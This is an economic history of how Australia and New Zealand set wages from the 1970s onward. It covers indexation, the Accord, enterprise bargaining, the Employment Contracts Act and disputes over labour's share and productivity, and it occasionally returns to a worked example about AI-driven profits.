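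The gain also depends on which firm earns the profit. In the lagging-pay case, suppose that half the workers are at a firm that earns all the extra profit. A tenth of its 12,000 profit gives each of them 24, while workers at the other firm still get 4. If the first firm has to pay a foreign AI supplier 5,000 a year, its profit falls to 7,000 and the bonus to 14. The supplier could put some of its profit into a bonus pool for its own staff, as SK hynix does, but a government that wanted everyone to share in that profit would have to use taxes.

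## Why Australia and New Zealand dismantled their systems

National wage decisions reached almost everyone on an award, whereas a bonus formula leaves out workers at other firms. Both countries still stopped using national decisions as the main way to raise pay. In 1991, New Zealand abolished its awards, and Australia's Commission agreed to let firms and unions negotiate most increases workplace by workplace. Australia had by then spent 17 years trying to control wages, after award rates rose by a record amount in 1974.

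### The wage surge of 1974

In the early 1970s, wage increases spread from Australia's strongest unions to the rest through the usual comparisons between awards. In the year to July 1974, men's award rates rose by 27.3 per cent, according to Plowman's *Wage Indexation*. Women's rose by 39.2 per cent because the Commission was also phasing in equal pay. The prices-plus-productivity rule would have given less than 20 per cent even at the end of 1974, when inflation had reached nearly 20 per cent, because output per worker was falling.

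Wages and salaries rose to 68 per cent of GDP in the June quarter of 1975, from about 61 per cent in 1966-67, though the earlier figure is one the unions later used and may not be strictly comparable. Company profits fell to 11 per cent of GDP, from at least 16 per cent in earlier years. Private investment dropped sharply, which employers blamed on lost profits, and unemployment reached its highest level since the war.

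The gain came out of profits because there was no extra output to pay for it. In the worked example, there is plenty of extra output after AI, so raising pay by 27.3 per cent, from 60 to about 76, would still leave the owners with more than 12,000, three times their income before AI.

Gough Whitlam's Labor government could do little about wages directly, because the constitution gave parliament no general power over prices or incomes and voters refused to add one in a 1973 referendum. The government had to persuade the Commission to act.

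### Indexation, 1975 to 1981

The government proposed indexing wages to prices, as Australia had done through quarterly adjustments until 1953. Unions wanted to keep the gains of 1974 without having to strike for them again, and ministers wanted smaller, more orderly claims. Private employers objected that full indexation would fix labour's share at its new high level. It would also compensate workers for higher import prices and excise duties, neither of which gave firms more money to pay wages.

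In April 1975 the Commission began adjusting award rates for consumer prices every quarter. It held a national hearing each time and could grant less than the full price increase. In return, unions could make claims outside these hearings only in special circumstances, such as when their members' work had become more demanding or their award had missed the increases of 1974. The Commission called this "substantial compliance" and warned that it would end indexation if unions did not comply.

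In the first year workers received full compensation for inflation. From 1976 the Commission often gave the full percentage only up to a certain wage and a flat amount above it. When prices rose by 3 per cent in the March quarter of 1976, workers on up to $125 a week got 3 per cent and everybody else got $3.80. For someone on $250, that was 1.5 per cent. Better-paid workers resented the shrinking gap, and in 1978 the Commission returned to equal percentages, now every six months. It still held most increases below inflation, partly because the government was raising the price of Australian oil to the world level and the Commission did not want wages to follow. Plowman (1982), in *Indexation and beyond*, lists the decisions:

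| Quarters | Rise in prices | Rise in award pay |
|---|---|---|
| June and September 1978 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| December 1978 and March 1979 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| June and September 1979 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| December 1979 and March 1980 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| June and September 1980 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| December 1980 and March 1981 | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| All six, compounded | 30.8% | 25.6% |

Award pay therefore lost 4 per cent of its purchasing power. Unions won back almost exactly that much through the rule about more demanding work. In December 1978 the Commission gave truck drivers $8 a week because their work had changed, and one industry after another then claimed a similar amount. Justice Williams had just over two months to examine the metal industry award, which applied to more than 600,000 employees at over 10,000 establishments. He inspected 38 companies and found that new technology had changed only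 some jobs. All grades received an increase anyway, on the theory that a modest rise for everyone would cost no more than a larger one for those who qualified. By April 1981 about 80 per cent of the workforce had received a similar increase.

Plowman compares this round to a decentralised productivity increase. The Commission had undertaken to consider productivity every year but held no such review, so workers who produced more had to find another way to get higher pay.

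Malcolm Fraser's conservative government, which took office in late 1975, made the bargain less attractive to unions. It weakened and then abolished both the tribunal that supervised price increases and the automatic adjustment of income tax for inflation. It also asked the Commission to give workers little or no compensation for inflation, while its policies added an average of about 2¼ percentage points a year to consumer prices between 1975 and 1979.

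In April 1981 the Commission tried again with new rules that promised near-automatic compensation for 80 per cent of price rises. In May the government approved a 20 per cent rise for members of parliament. After a severe dispute, Telecom, the government-owned telephone company, agreed to raise the pay of 25,000 technicians by $15 to $23 a week. The Commission would not approve the agreement because it broke the rules, but added that Telecom would be "industrially naive" not to pay. Truck drivers and their employers then agreed on a rise of about $20. The Commission refused again, and the drivers stopped work across the country. The government asked the Commission to loosen the rules so that Fraser could settle the dispute and leave for the royal wedding in London. Instead, the Commission ended indexation on 31 July.

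### From free bargaining to the Accord

Ministers expected pay to follow conditions in each industry after wage indexation ended, but the metal industry's agreement of December 1981 set the pattern for nearly everyone. Even the depressed slaughtering and pastoral industries followed it, adjusting their awards eight or nine months later. Excluding the shorter working week, metal fitters' award pay rose by 18.6 per cent in the 17 months after indexation ended, compared with 20 per cent in the last 25 months of indexation.

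By December 1982 the metal industry was in its worst slump since the 1930s, and its unions had prepared a long list of new claims. The government, which had wanted to leave wages to the market, now asked for a 12-month freeze. *Full circle* (Plowman 1984) suggests that ministers may also have hoped to provoke strikes and fight an election on law and order. The Commission froze award pay for six months, but let workers who had not yet caught up with the metal industry do so.

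The Labor opposition had meanwhile negotiated an alternative with the ACTU, agreed in February 1983 at the start of an election campaign. Under this Accord, unions would limit their claims to national increases. A Labor government would support full indexation, use its budget to create jobs, and improve the "social wage", meaning health insurance, benefits and lower taxes on modest incomes. Labor won in March under Hawke, the unions' former advocate.

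At a national summit in April, employers also accepted a return to central wage-setting, though not indexation to prices. The Commission restored indexation in September with an increase of 4.3 per cent. Having learned from 1981, it would not change an award until each union concerned had publicly promised to make no extra claims, and only two unions hesitated.

Unions largely kept the promise. By June 1986, according to the Commission's own assessment, which Plowman quotes, pay had grown little beyond the national increases. Working days lost to strikes had fallen to 40 per cent of the previous ten years' average, and unemployment had fallen from 10.3 to 7.9 per cent. The Commission also noted that profits' share of income was back near its late-1960s level. Central wage-setting, with the unions' agreement, had helped to reverse the shift of 1974.

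However, indexation worked badly when the currency fell, as it did in 1985. A cheaper dollar should have helped local manufacturers by making imports more expensive, but if wages rose with import prices, manufacturers' costs would rise too and they would lose part of that advantage. Official statisticians attributed 1.2 percentage points of a 3.8 per cent rise in consumer prices to overseas causes. The unions had accepted one wage increase below inflation in the superannuation deal, but by late 1986 the ACTU feared that the system would destroy itself and proposed a replacement.

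### Pay rises for efficiency, 1987 to 1990

In March 1987 the Commission replaced indexation with a two-tier system. The first tier gave all award workers a rise of $10 a week, and the second allowed up to 4 per cent more if their union and employer agreed on ways to improve efficiency. Workers agreed, for example, to receive their wages by bank transfer, spend less time on tea breaks and washing up, work more varied hours and do jobs that had belonged to other trades. Earlier national decisions had divided the country's income, but the Commission now also expected workers to help increase it.

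The 4 per cent soon became another general increase. More than 80 per cent of award workers had received it by January 1989 and nearly all by the end of that year, although some workplaces must have gained far more than others. Workers at efficient firms were at a disadvantage because they had fewer old practices to give up.

From August 1988 the Commission sought deeper changes under its structural efficiency principle, asking unions and employers to review whole awards, make it easier for workers to do a wider range of tasks, and link pay to training. In August 1989 it offered pay rises of $10 to $15 a week and held back a second instalment of the same size until each award had made progress on these changes. Wooden and Sloan (1998), in *Industrial Relations Reform and Labour Market Outcomes*, cite surveys that found firms had generally failed to carry out the changes their industries had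 agreed to.

In the lagging-pay case, a 4 per cent increase would raise pay only from 60 to 62.40, and labour's share from 30 to 31.2 per cent. Workers would also have to offer something in return, even though the gain came from technology rather than their old practices.

### The move to enterprise bargaining

By 1991 the government and the ACTU both wanted enterprise bargaining. In April the Commission refused to introduce it, saying that unions and employers lacked the "maturity" for such bargaining, disagreed about its form, and might produce "excessive wage outcomes". It awarded a 2.5 per cent wage increase under the existing rules instead.

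In October the Commission gave way. It still thought the two sides had not faced the practical problems, but it doubted that more delay would resolve their disagreements. Under its new principle, it would approve an agreement only if the firm had introduced measures intended to produce real productivity gains. The workers who produced a gain could now keep it, whereas the Commission had previously shared gains nationally. General increases in award rates became more important for hairdressers and others with little productivity growth to offer.

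Wooden and Sloan say that the Commission then obstructed enterprise bargaining by declining to approve agreements. In July 1992 parliament reduced its power to intervene, and four more Acts followed:

| Year | Government | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Labor, under Paul Keating | Made awards a "safety net" beneath enterprise agreements; allowed collective agreements without a union |
| 1996 | Conservative, under John Howard | Introduced individual agreements; limited awards to 20 subjects |
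| 2005 | Conservative, under Howard | Gave minimum wages to a separate Fair Pay Commission; let agreements remove most award conditions |
| 2009 | Labor, under Kevin Rudd | Required agreements to leave workers better off overall than the award; put minimum and award wages under one tribunal again |

### New Zealand, 1968 to 1991

New Zealand's Court could raise every award at once through a general wage order. The national federation of unions or of employers could apply for one, and the Court could also issue one on its own initiative. Parliament kept this power in the *General Wage Orders Act 1977* (New Zealand Legislation). After the Second World War, these orders overshadowed bargaining between individual unions and employers. They mostly followed the cost of living.

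In 1967 the price of wool collapsed, and the New Zealand government devalued the currency and tried to cool the economy. The unions' Federation of Labour asked for a general wage increase of 7.6 per cent. In June 1968 the Court accepted that living costs had risen and that the low-paid would suffer most, but awarded nothing because the economy was weak. *The Nil Wage Order* (Franks, 2008) describes the strikes and protests that followed.

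Employers then helped to rescue the system. They joined the unions in asking the government to make prices the Court's "primary consideration", as the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Arbitration Court Criteria*. When the government would not change the rules, the two federations applied together for another order. Prices had risen by 10.2 per cent in two years, according to the Association's *Arbitration Court Reserves Decision*. The Court's union and employer members outvoted the judge and granted a 5 per cent wage increase. The finance minister, Robert Muldoon, called them an "unholy alliance".

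Industrial disputes rose by 70 per cent the next year, according to Te Ara, the official encyclopedia, which says the episode permanently damaged public faith in arbitration. Franks warns against exaggeration, because the meat industry alone accounted for 61 per cent of the working time lost in 1968, and arbitration lasted another 23 years. But strong unions had begun to bargain regularly for pay above their awards.

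Australia brought wages back under central control in 1975. New Zealand's governments instead imposed controls by decree, including a freeze from 1982 to 1984. General wage orders continued, but there was little agreement about their purpose. In 1978 the government asked the Court for 2 per cent and the unions asked for 14. Papers Past's *Wage order too much for some, but not enough for others* reports that the employers' member of the Court dissented because he thought the result too generous.

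New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984 under David Lange, floated the currency, ended farm subsidies, opened the economy to imports and began to sell state enterprises. It was more cautious about wages because of its links with the unions. In 1984 it made arbitration voluntary, expecting the large occupational awards to break up into agreements suited to each firm. The awards survived, partly because each one still bound every employer in its occupation. A 1987 Act let unions take individual firms out of an award, but most unions preferred awards. *Different Paths to Neo-Liberalism* (Bray and Walsh, 1998) reports that the number of workers on enterprise agreements fell by 60 per cent under Labour.

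New Zealand's conservative National Party won the October 1990 election, and in May 1991 parliament passed the Employment Contracts Act. The Act abolished awards and ended unions' exclusive right to represent workers in their occupations. Workers could negotiate alone or choose any agent, but they could not lawfully strike to win a contract with several employers. Anderson (1991), in *The Employment Contracts Act 1991*, calls it the country's most radical labour law since 1894 and points out that it does not mention trade unions. Statutory minimums survived, including a minimum wage and paid holidays, and a specialist court continued to hear disputes.

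Awards and other multi-employer contracts covered 59 per cent of employees in May 1991 and 8 per cent by August 1992, according to figures that Wooden and Sloan reproduce.

### Causes inside the system

Of the internal causes, leapfrogging has the best evidence. In the 1974 round, which began with the truck drivers, and again in 1981-82, a wage increase in one industry spread to others regardless of their productivity or profits. The principle of comparative wage justice encouraged this.

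Defenders of arbitration reply that workers compare their pay with other people's whether or not there is a tribunal. The Commission argued this in 1986, when some employers wanted industries to bargain separately. It pointed out that a settlement in one strategic industry had spread to the rest in the late 1960s and again in 1981-82, when central control was weak. The Accord supports this argument, since leapfrogging almost stopped after unions promised to make no extra claims. But arbitration had also made comparisons easier. Bray and Walsh explain that its registration rules led to many small unions, often several in the same workplace, so neighbouring workers could be on different awards.

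Inflation and unemployment are a weaker explanation. The Australian Treasury argued in 1982 that indexation had protected the real pay of people with jobs while unemployment stayed high. But wages grew faster when the Commission abandoned indexation. After indexation returned, inflation fell from 11.5 per cent in 1982-83 to 5.8 per cent in 1984-85, though the wage freeze and the recession had helped. Bray and Walsh judge that Australia did better than New Zealand in the 1980s on growth, jobs and inflation.

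Inflation also does not fit the timing as an explanation for why the two countries dismantled their systems. It can explain why Australian governments and tribunals kept changing the rules between 1975 and 1987, but by the second half of 1991 it had dropped to about 3 per cent in both Australia and New Zealand. Unemployment was then around 10 per cent in both countries, which weakened the unions' ability to resist change.

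Unions did more damage by choosing to leave the system. National wage restraint lasted only while the strongest unions accepted it, because employers could pay more than the award. Those unions had the most to gain by leaving. In 1968 Tom Skinner, president of New Zealand's Federation of Labour, wanted to preserve arbitration because he thought weak groups of workers would not survive without it. The Auckland meat workers could win increases by striking, and their president said of Skinner's return to the Court, "I think it stinks." Australia's telephone technicians and truck drivers made a similar choice in 1981.

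By 1991 even the ACTU supported enterprise bargaining, after a decade in which real award wages fell. Defenders of arbitration can say that Australian unions chose bargaining on top of awards and did not ask to give up their role in bargaining. The unions opposed non-union collective agreements, which parliament allowed in 1993, and lobbied until the procedure was so complicated that few employers used it. New Zealand's unions stayed with awards for as long as the law allowed.

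### Causes outside the system

Plowman notes in *Protecting The Low Income Earner* that tariffs had supported wage regulation from the start. Deakin's scheme ended in 1908, but tariffs continued to protect firms that paid award wages.

Suppose an imported product costs 100 and a 35 per cent tariff raises its price to 135. A local firm can then charge 135 and spend 81, or 60 per cent, on wages. If the government cuts the tariff to 10 per cent, the firm can charge only 110, and 81 is now 74 per cent of the price. To get back to 60 per cent, the firm must cut pay by about 19 per cent or raise output per worker by about 23 per cent. A uniform wage increase makes this harder for the weakest firms. Wooden and Sloan conclude that the centralised system of 1983 could not last in the long run alongside lower tariffs and a floating dollar. Franks sees New Zealand's arbitration system as part of a protected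 economy that depended on selling food to Britain and changed when Britain joined the European Community.

Defenders can reply that open economies have also set wages centrally. Sweden's exporters faced world prices throughout the period when its unions and employers negotiated national pay. Salter would have welcomed the pressure on weak firms if their workers could find jobs at stronger ones, but that was difficult when a tenth of the workforce was unemployed. The Commission also showed in 1986 that it could leave import prices out of a wage increase. Import competition was probably a good reason to let pay respond more to conditions at each firm, but it did not require governments to abolish legal minimum rates, and Australia kept them.

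Employers' campaigns help explain how far New Zealand went. According to Anderson, the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large companies, proposed the kind of law that parliament passed in 1991. The Employers' Federation was slower to agree, but did so after its leadership changed in 1989. While the bill was being drafted, an official wrote that the government had consulted the Federation informally but had not consulted the unions. The Spinoff quotes a letter from the Roundtable's director, Roger Kerr, predicting that "much of our framework will emerge, but with some blemishes".

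Kerr's *The New Zealand Employment Contracts Act* lists the other reforms of the period, including the removal of almost all subsidies and a cut in the top income tax rate from 66 to 33 per cent. Supporters of the Employment Contracts Act saw the labour market as the last large market that governments had not freed. But Harbridge and Rea, in *Collective Bargaining and the Labour Market Flexibility Debate in New Zealand*, argue that policy assumed the wage-setting system was rigid, although it had shown considerable flexibility between 1984 and 1990. Anderson adds that a significant number of employers were reasonably happy with the system.

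Campaigning mattered less in Australia. The Business Council had argued for enterprise bargaining since the 1980s, but mainstream employers had accepted central wage-setting in 1983, and many still valued the unions' cooperation under the Accord. A Labor government and the ACTU eventually adopted enterprise bargaining. The Commission took longer to accept it than most employers did.

Party politics best explains why two similar systems ended so differently. Under Labor and Labour governments, both countries floated their currencies within about 15 months of each other and then cut tariffs. Hawke's government in Australia worked through the ACTU, while Lange's in New Zealand kept the unions at a distance. Neilson's *Convergence and Divergence* also stresses each governing party's relationship with the unions.

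That relationship depended partly on how wages were set. Bray and Walsh argue that the return to national wage cases in 1975 strengthened the ACTU, because the main bargaining took place at its level. It could offer the Labor Party wage restraint across the whole union movement. New Zealand's Federation of Labour could not make that offer, because its strongest members had been bargaining for themselves since 1968.

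The structure of each parliament also affected how far governments could go. New Zealand had a single chamber, so a government with a majority could pass almost anything. In Australia, Howard had to bargain with a small party that held the balance of power in the Senate, and he weakened his 1996 Act to get it through. He won control of the Senate in 2005 and passed the far more radical Work Choices Act that December.

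The constitution gave arbitration in Australia less protection than *Globalisation and labour market deregulation in Australia and New Zealand* suggests. The Howard government based Work Choices on parliament's separate power over corporations, and the High Court upheld the law in 2006. Voters did more than the constitution to preserve awards. Unions campaigned against Work Choices, and in 2007 Howard lost both the election and his own seat. The new Labor government restored a stronger role for awards in 2009.

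## Pay and productivity after dismantling

Supporters of enterprise bargaining in Australia and of the Employment Contracts Act in New Zealand expected output per hour to grow faster once firms could negotiate directly with their workers. In Australia, growth sped up for a few years and then slowed. Labour's share of income fell in both countries.

### Australia's record

The figures below come from *Productivity growth and wages* (2023) by the Productivity Commission, a government research agency that has no part in setting wages. The paper averages growth over whole business cycles because output per hour swings with booms and recessions. Pay means everything employers provide per hour worked, including superannuation. Pay at producer prices, the version that determines labour's share, is adjusted for the prices of what the economy produces.

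| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | Pay at consumer prices | Pay at producer prices | Labour's share in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988-89 to 1994-95 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 64% |
| 1994-95 to 1997-98 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 64% |
| 1997-98 to 2003-04 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 62% |
| 2003-04 to 2009-10 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 59% |
| 2009-10 to 2017-18 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 58% |
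| 2017-18 to 2021-22 | 1.1% | 1.3% | −0.2% | 55% |

Economists disagree about the mid-1990s productivity surge, which did not last. Some credited the economic reforms of the time, including enterprise bargaining. John Quiggin argued that official figures overstated the surge and that part of it came from people working at a pace they could not sustain.

Peetz's *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* compares productivity growth under successive labour laws. It uses output per hour in the market sector, which leaves out most government, health and education. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent a year under the awards of the 1960s and 1970s, 2.5 per cent under the 1996 Act and 1.2 per cent under Work Choices. Peetz concludes that the choice of labour law made little difference. He also cites Keith Hancock, who compared industries and found no effect of enterprise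 bargaining on productivity.

This is good evidence that dismantling brought no lasting acceleration in productivity growth, but weak evidence about the effect of any particular law. The 1996 Act came in the middle of the surge, so the average for its period includes growth that was already under way. Work Choices operated in full for only about two years, which is too short to judge its effect on productivity.

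A more basic problem is that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effects of dismantling from those of other changes in the same years. Australia also floated its currency, cut tariffs, adopted computers and went through a mining boom, while productivity growth slowed in most rich countries. New Zealand, the most similar country, cannot show what would have happened if Australia had kept national wage cases, because it dismantled its system too.

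### Unions, coverage and inequality

According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, the share of employees who belonged to a union fell from about 41 per cent in 1992 to 25 per cent in 2000 and 18 per cent in 2010. It was down to 12.5 per cent in 2022, then rose to 13.1 per cent in 2024, which Greenwell describes as the first increase in over a decade.

The use of awards fell after 1990 and later partly recovered. Awards covered about 80 per cent of employees in 1990, though many earned more than the award. By 2010 only about 15 per cent received exactly the award rate, and about 43 per cent had a collective agreement. Collective agreements then became less common, and more workers relied on the award. In 2025 about 21 per cent received an award rate.

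Pay became more unequal over the long run. The Productivity Commission finds that, among full-time adult employees below management level, real pay grew faster for higher earners between 1975 and 2021, though the gap changed little in the last decade of that period. The minimum wage also fell behind average earnings, as Hamilton's long-run figures showed. Inequality in household incomes after tax and benefits grew only modestly from the mid-1990s, partly because governments redistributed income.

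The Productivity Commission also tested whether household incomes become more unequal when capital's share of income rises. Using household survey data from 2001 to 2020, it found a tiny effect that was positive in some years and negative in others. Many people with capital income are retired and not rich, which weakens the link. But capital made up only about a tenth of market income in the survey, far less than its share of national income, partly because the survey leaves out companies' retained profits. The test therefore probably understates how much company owners gain when labour's share falls.

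### Has pay separated from productivity?

Economists call a lasting gap between growth in output per hour and growth in real pay "decoupling". Australia's gap averaged about half a percentage point a year from 1988-89 to 2021-22, when pay is adjusted for producer prices. A gap of that size lowers labour's share from 64 per cent to about 56 per cent over 27 years, close to the fall in the table.

The choice of price index can reverse the result for a single period. Between 2003-04 and 2009-10, export prices rose sharply and imports were cheap. Measured against consumer prices, pay rose by 1.4 per cent a year, faster than productivity, but it rose by only 0.2 per cent a year against producer prices, the prices of Australian output. The pattern reversed when export prices fell. From 2011 to 2016, pay rose by 2.2 per cent a year against producer prices and 0.5 per cent against consumer prices.

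Estimates of the pay gap and of labour's share also depend on the start and end years. From 1959-60, output per hour grew by 1.79 per cent a year and pay at producer prices by 1.56, a gap of less than a quarter of a point. From 1985-86, the gap is 0.6 points. Wages grew faster than productivity in the 1960s and 1970s, so the longer series includes the rise in labour's share as well as its later fall. Labour's share was 61 per cent in 2015-16, when commodity prices were low, and 55 per cent in 2021-22, when they were high. Its fall since 1994-95 is therefore three points if the series ends in 2015-16 and nine if it ends in 2021-22.

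Mining is the most contentious choice. The Productivity Commission split the fall in labour's share between industries by separating two effects:

- Labour's share can fall inside an industry.
- An industry where labour's share is already low can become a larger part of the economy.

Mining accounted for 59 per cent of the total fall in labour's share and agriculture for 22 per cent, although the two industries make up under 6 per cent of hours worked. Most of mining's effect came from its growth. Without the two industries, labour's share fell only from 65 to 64 per cent, and nearly all of the gap between pay and productivity disappeared. The Productivity Commission concluded that this decoupling had played a minor part in most workers' pay.

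The figure for agriculture is unreliable. The Productivity Commission's own estimates put labour's share of farm income at 87 per cent in 1994-95, 69 per cent a year later and 24 per cent in 2021-22. Farm income varies with weather and world prices, and the method assumes that farmers pay themselves an ordinary employee's wage even in a bad year. Comparing an unusually poor year with an unusually good one exaggerates the industry's part in the decline.

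### Greenwell's reply

Greenwell, a senior economist at the ACTU, applied the Productivity Commission's method to a longer period. From September 1992 to December 2024, output per hour rose by 49.2 per cent and pay, adjusted for producer prices, rose by 31.0 per cent. He points out that a gap had opened before the mining boom. By the end of 2003, output per hour had risen by 28.0 per cent and pay by 19.8 per cent.

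He then removed mining, agriculture, public administration, education and health. In the remaining industries, output per hour rose by 53.0 per cent and pay by 46.1 per cent between 1994-95 and 2023-24. This gap is much smaller, and would reduce a labour share of 65 per cent to about 62.

His breakdown of the fall in labour's share over those years, in percentage points, shows where the two sides part:

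| | Change inside industries | Change in industries' size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and agriculture | −3.0 | −3.7 | −6.7 |
| Other market industries | −4.1 | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Public administration, education and health | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Whole economy | −6.8 | −0.2 | −7.0 |

The last column supports the Productivity Commission, since mining and agriculture account for 6.7 of the 7.0 points. Greenwell relies on the first column, where other market industries contribute most of the fall. Workers' share shrank within those industries, but the simultaneous growth of industries that pay out more of their income as wages hid much of the loss. The last column is the better guide to why national income shifted towards capital, and the first is the better guide to whether workers lost ground to their employers.

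Greenwell attributes the losses within industries mainly to falling union membership, restrictions on strikes and the growth of insecure work, which weakened workers' bargaining power. He shows that wage growth slowed between 2010 and 2019 as collective agreements covered fewer employees, and that it was lower when more people wanted extra hours. Both patterns fit his explanation, but the end of the mining boom and the fall in inflation in the same decade would also have slowed wage growth.

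His best outside evidence is Alexander Guschanski and Özlem Onaran's study of industries in 14 rich countries from 1970 to 2014, which found that bargaining power mattered more than technology. The International Monetary Fund reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, though it admitted the two effects are very hard to separate. Bargaining power is therefore a plausible cause of the smaller gap outside mining, but nobody has measured how much of that gap it explains.

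### The case that the link holds

*Unbroken*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, presents the contrary case. It adapts a method that the economists Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers applied to the United States. It estimates how much pay eventually rises when productivity rises by 1 per cent, rather than comparing their growth rates, and allows for delays of up to two years and for spare labour.

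Between 1992 and 2018 the figure was 0.92 per cent, and between 1978 and 1991 it was close to zero. The centre takes this as evidence that enterprise bargaining strengthened the link between pay and productivity. But the earlier period includes most of the Accord, when the government and unions deliberately held real wages down while output per hour grew. The result shows that central wage-setting can break the link when the people running it want to, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under a tribunal that tries to pass productivity gains on.

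The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. With only employees' hours, which match the pay data better, it falls to 0.67 for the period since 1992, and the test for a stable long-run relationship fails. For the period since 2000, it is 0.52.

Even at the higher estimate, workers can benefit from every productivity gain while the labour share falls. Suppose the labour share starts at 60 per cent and output per hour grows by 1.5 per cent a year for 30 years. If pay rises by 0.92 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in output per hour, the share would end at about 58 per cent. If pay rises by only 0.67 per cent, it would end at about 52 per cent.

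The centre also attributes 40 per cent of the rise in capital's share, on its measure, to housing, which grew from 2.4 per cent of national income in 1960 to 8.2 per cent in 2018. Most of housing's contribution must have come before the mid-1990s, because in the Productivity Commission's breakdown housing contributed nothing to the fall in labour's share after 1994-95.

Peetz uses national accounts figures to dispute some economists' argument that a larger profit share is justified because profits pay for investment. Over the decade from March 2015, profits rose by 2.8 percentage points as a share of national income, while private business investment fell by 1.4 percentage points of GDP. Some of that fall was likely anyway, since mining companies were finishing very large projects in 2015, but the extra profits did not prevent it.

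Mining may be Australia's closest preview of AI's effects. In 2021-22 it produced $777 per hour worked, against $87 across the whole economy. Even if such an industry pays its few workers very well and pay elsewhere keeps up with productivity there, labour's share of national income can still fall. Bargaining in other industries does not give workers a share of the profits that caused the fall.

### New Zealand after 1991

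New Zealand's change was faster. Union membership halved, from about 600,000 in May 1991 to about 300,000 at the end of 1999, even though employment was growing. Many new contracts dropped extra pay for overtime and weekends. In 2000 a Labour-led government replaced the Employment Contracts Act with a law that gave unions the sole right to negotiate collective agreements. The new law did not bring awards back, and fewer than one employee in five now belongs to a union.

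New Zealand's output per hour grew roughly half as fast as Australia's during the 1990s. This counts against the prediction that a freer labour market would help New Zealand catch up, although it was already falling behind before the Act.

Labour's share of income is harder to measure because researchers divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital in different ways. The simplest measure, employees' pay as a share of GDP, fell by roughly five percentage points between 1990 and the early 2000s and then recovered part of the loss. Paul Conway, Lisa Meehan and Dean Parham at New Zealand's Productivity Commission compared pay, adjusted for producer prices, with output per hour in the market sector, much as their Australian counterparts did later. They also found that pay lagged productivity in the 1990s.

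The Employment Contracts Act cannot explain the whole decline. Labour's share had already dropped sharply during the wage freeze of 1982 to 1984, when arbitration still existed. In 1991 the government also cut welfare benefits while unemployment was above 10 per cent. The cuts and the unemployment would each have weakened workers' bargaining position even without the Act. Household incomes became much more unequal between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Benefit cuts and lower top tax rates caused much of the increase, and inequality has changed little since.

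### Fair Pay Agreements, 2022 to 2023

In October 2022 a Labour government brought back something close to the award. Under the Fair Pay Agreements Act, a union could start bargaining for a whole occupation or industry if it had the support of 1,000 of the workers or 10 per cent of them, whichever was fewer. It could also qualify by showing that the work was badly paid or that the workers had little bargaining power. The process then ran as follows:

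1. Unions negotiated with employers' associations over minimum pay, hours, overtime and training. Neither side could strike or lock workers out over the agreement.
2. Workers and employers each voted on the result.
3. If bargaining broke down, or the vote failed twice, the Employment Relations Authority could fix the terms itself.
4. The agreement bound every employer in the occupation or industry, including those that had taken no part.

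Unions applied to begin bargaining for groups such as bus drivers, supermarket staff and cleaners. The National Party won the election of October 2023, and its coalition repealed the Act that December. Nobody had completed an agreement by then, so the episode offers no evidence about pay or jobs. Employers' groups had objected to compulsion and to uniform terms for very different firms, the same complaints they had made about awards. The repeal shows how easily one election can remove such a system in a country with a single chamber of parliament.

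### Australia's annual wage review

The Fair Work Commission still holds a national wage case every year, though for far fewer people. Its decision directly sets pay for almost 2.8 million people, or 21.1 per cent of employees, according to the *Annual Wage Review 2026* (2026). These employees receive only 11.2 per cent of all wages. Over 70 per cent of them work part-time, more than half are casual, and 60 per cent are women. Award rates determine the pay of about 60 per cent of employees in hotels and restaurants, but under 1 per cent in mining.

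The review therefore has little influence on labour's share. In 2025 it raised award rates by 3.5 per cent, which added no more than 0.36 of a percentage point to national wage growth of 3.3 per cent. Some firms copy the increase, and agreements covering about 12 per cent of employees under enterprise bargaining tie their pay rises to it.

The Fair Work Act requires the tribunal to keep a "safety net of fair minimum wages". In doing so it must weigh:

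- the performance and competitiveness of the economy, including productivity, inflation and employment;
- gender equality;
- workforce participation;
- living standards and the needs of the low-paid;
- the effect on business;
- the need to encourage collective bargaining.

The legislation still includes both need and capacity to pay, but parliament assigned them no weights, just as the Arbitration Court assigned none to its seven indicators in 1953.

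The 2026 increase of 4.75 per cent left most award workers' real pay below its July 2021 level. War in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, and the Fair Work Commission thought it irresponsible to close the whole gap amid such uncertainty. About 100,000 workers in the lowest grades received a special increase, and the national minimum wage rose to $26.44 an hour.

The tribunal counted productivity growth in 2025 among the signs of a healthy economy. Output per hour rose by 1.0 per cent that year, although it fell by an average of 0.4 per cent a year over the five years to December 2025. The Australian Government (2026) told the tribunal that 1.0 per cent was above the 20-year average. The year before, the employer group Ai Group had argued in *Minimum wage decision higher than necessary given Australia's abysmal productivity* that real wages can rise sustainably only in proportion to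 productivity, and pointed out that output per combined unit of labour and capital had grown by just 0.07 per cent in the market sector.

The tribunal did not use a formula. Inflation was forecast at 4.8 per cent for the year to June 2026 and productivity growth at 1.0 per cent, so the prices-plus-productivity rule would have given a rise of about 5.8 per cent. Other workers did no better than those on awards. Wages generally rose 3.2 per cent over the year to June, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Annual wage growth of 3.2% in June quarter 2026* (2026), while consumer prices rose 4.2 per cent in the year to April.

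### Bargaining with several employers at once

The larger change came in 2022, when Anthony Albanese's Labor government passed the Secure Jobs, Better Pay Act. The act made it much easier for unions to negotiate one agreement with several employers. One route is for low-paid industries, and another is for firms with enough in common. Under the second, a union can bring an unwilling firm with at least 20 staff into the bargaining if most of its employees vote for it. If negotiations go on for at least nine months without a settlement, the Fair Work Commission can decide the remaining terms, so compulsory arbitration has returned as a last resort.

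The first big test was in child care, where the unions and a group of employers reached an agreement in 2024 that raised pay by 15 per cent over two years, and the federal government paid for it. Government money solved a problem that awards never could: most child-care centres had little profit to share. But it also means the case provides little evidence of what happens when employers have to fund a pay rise themselves.

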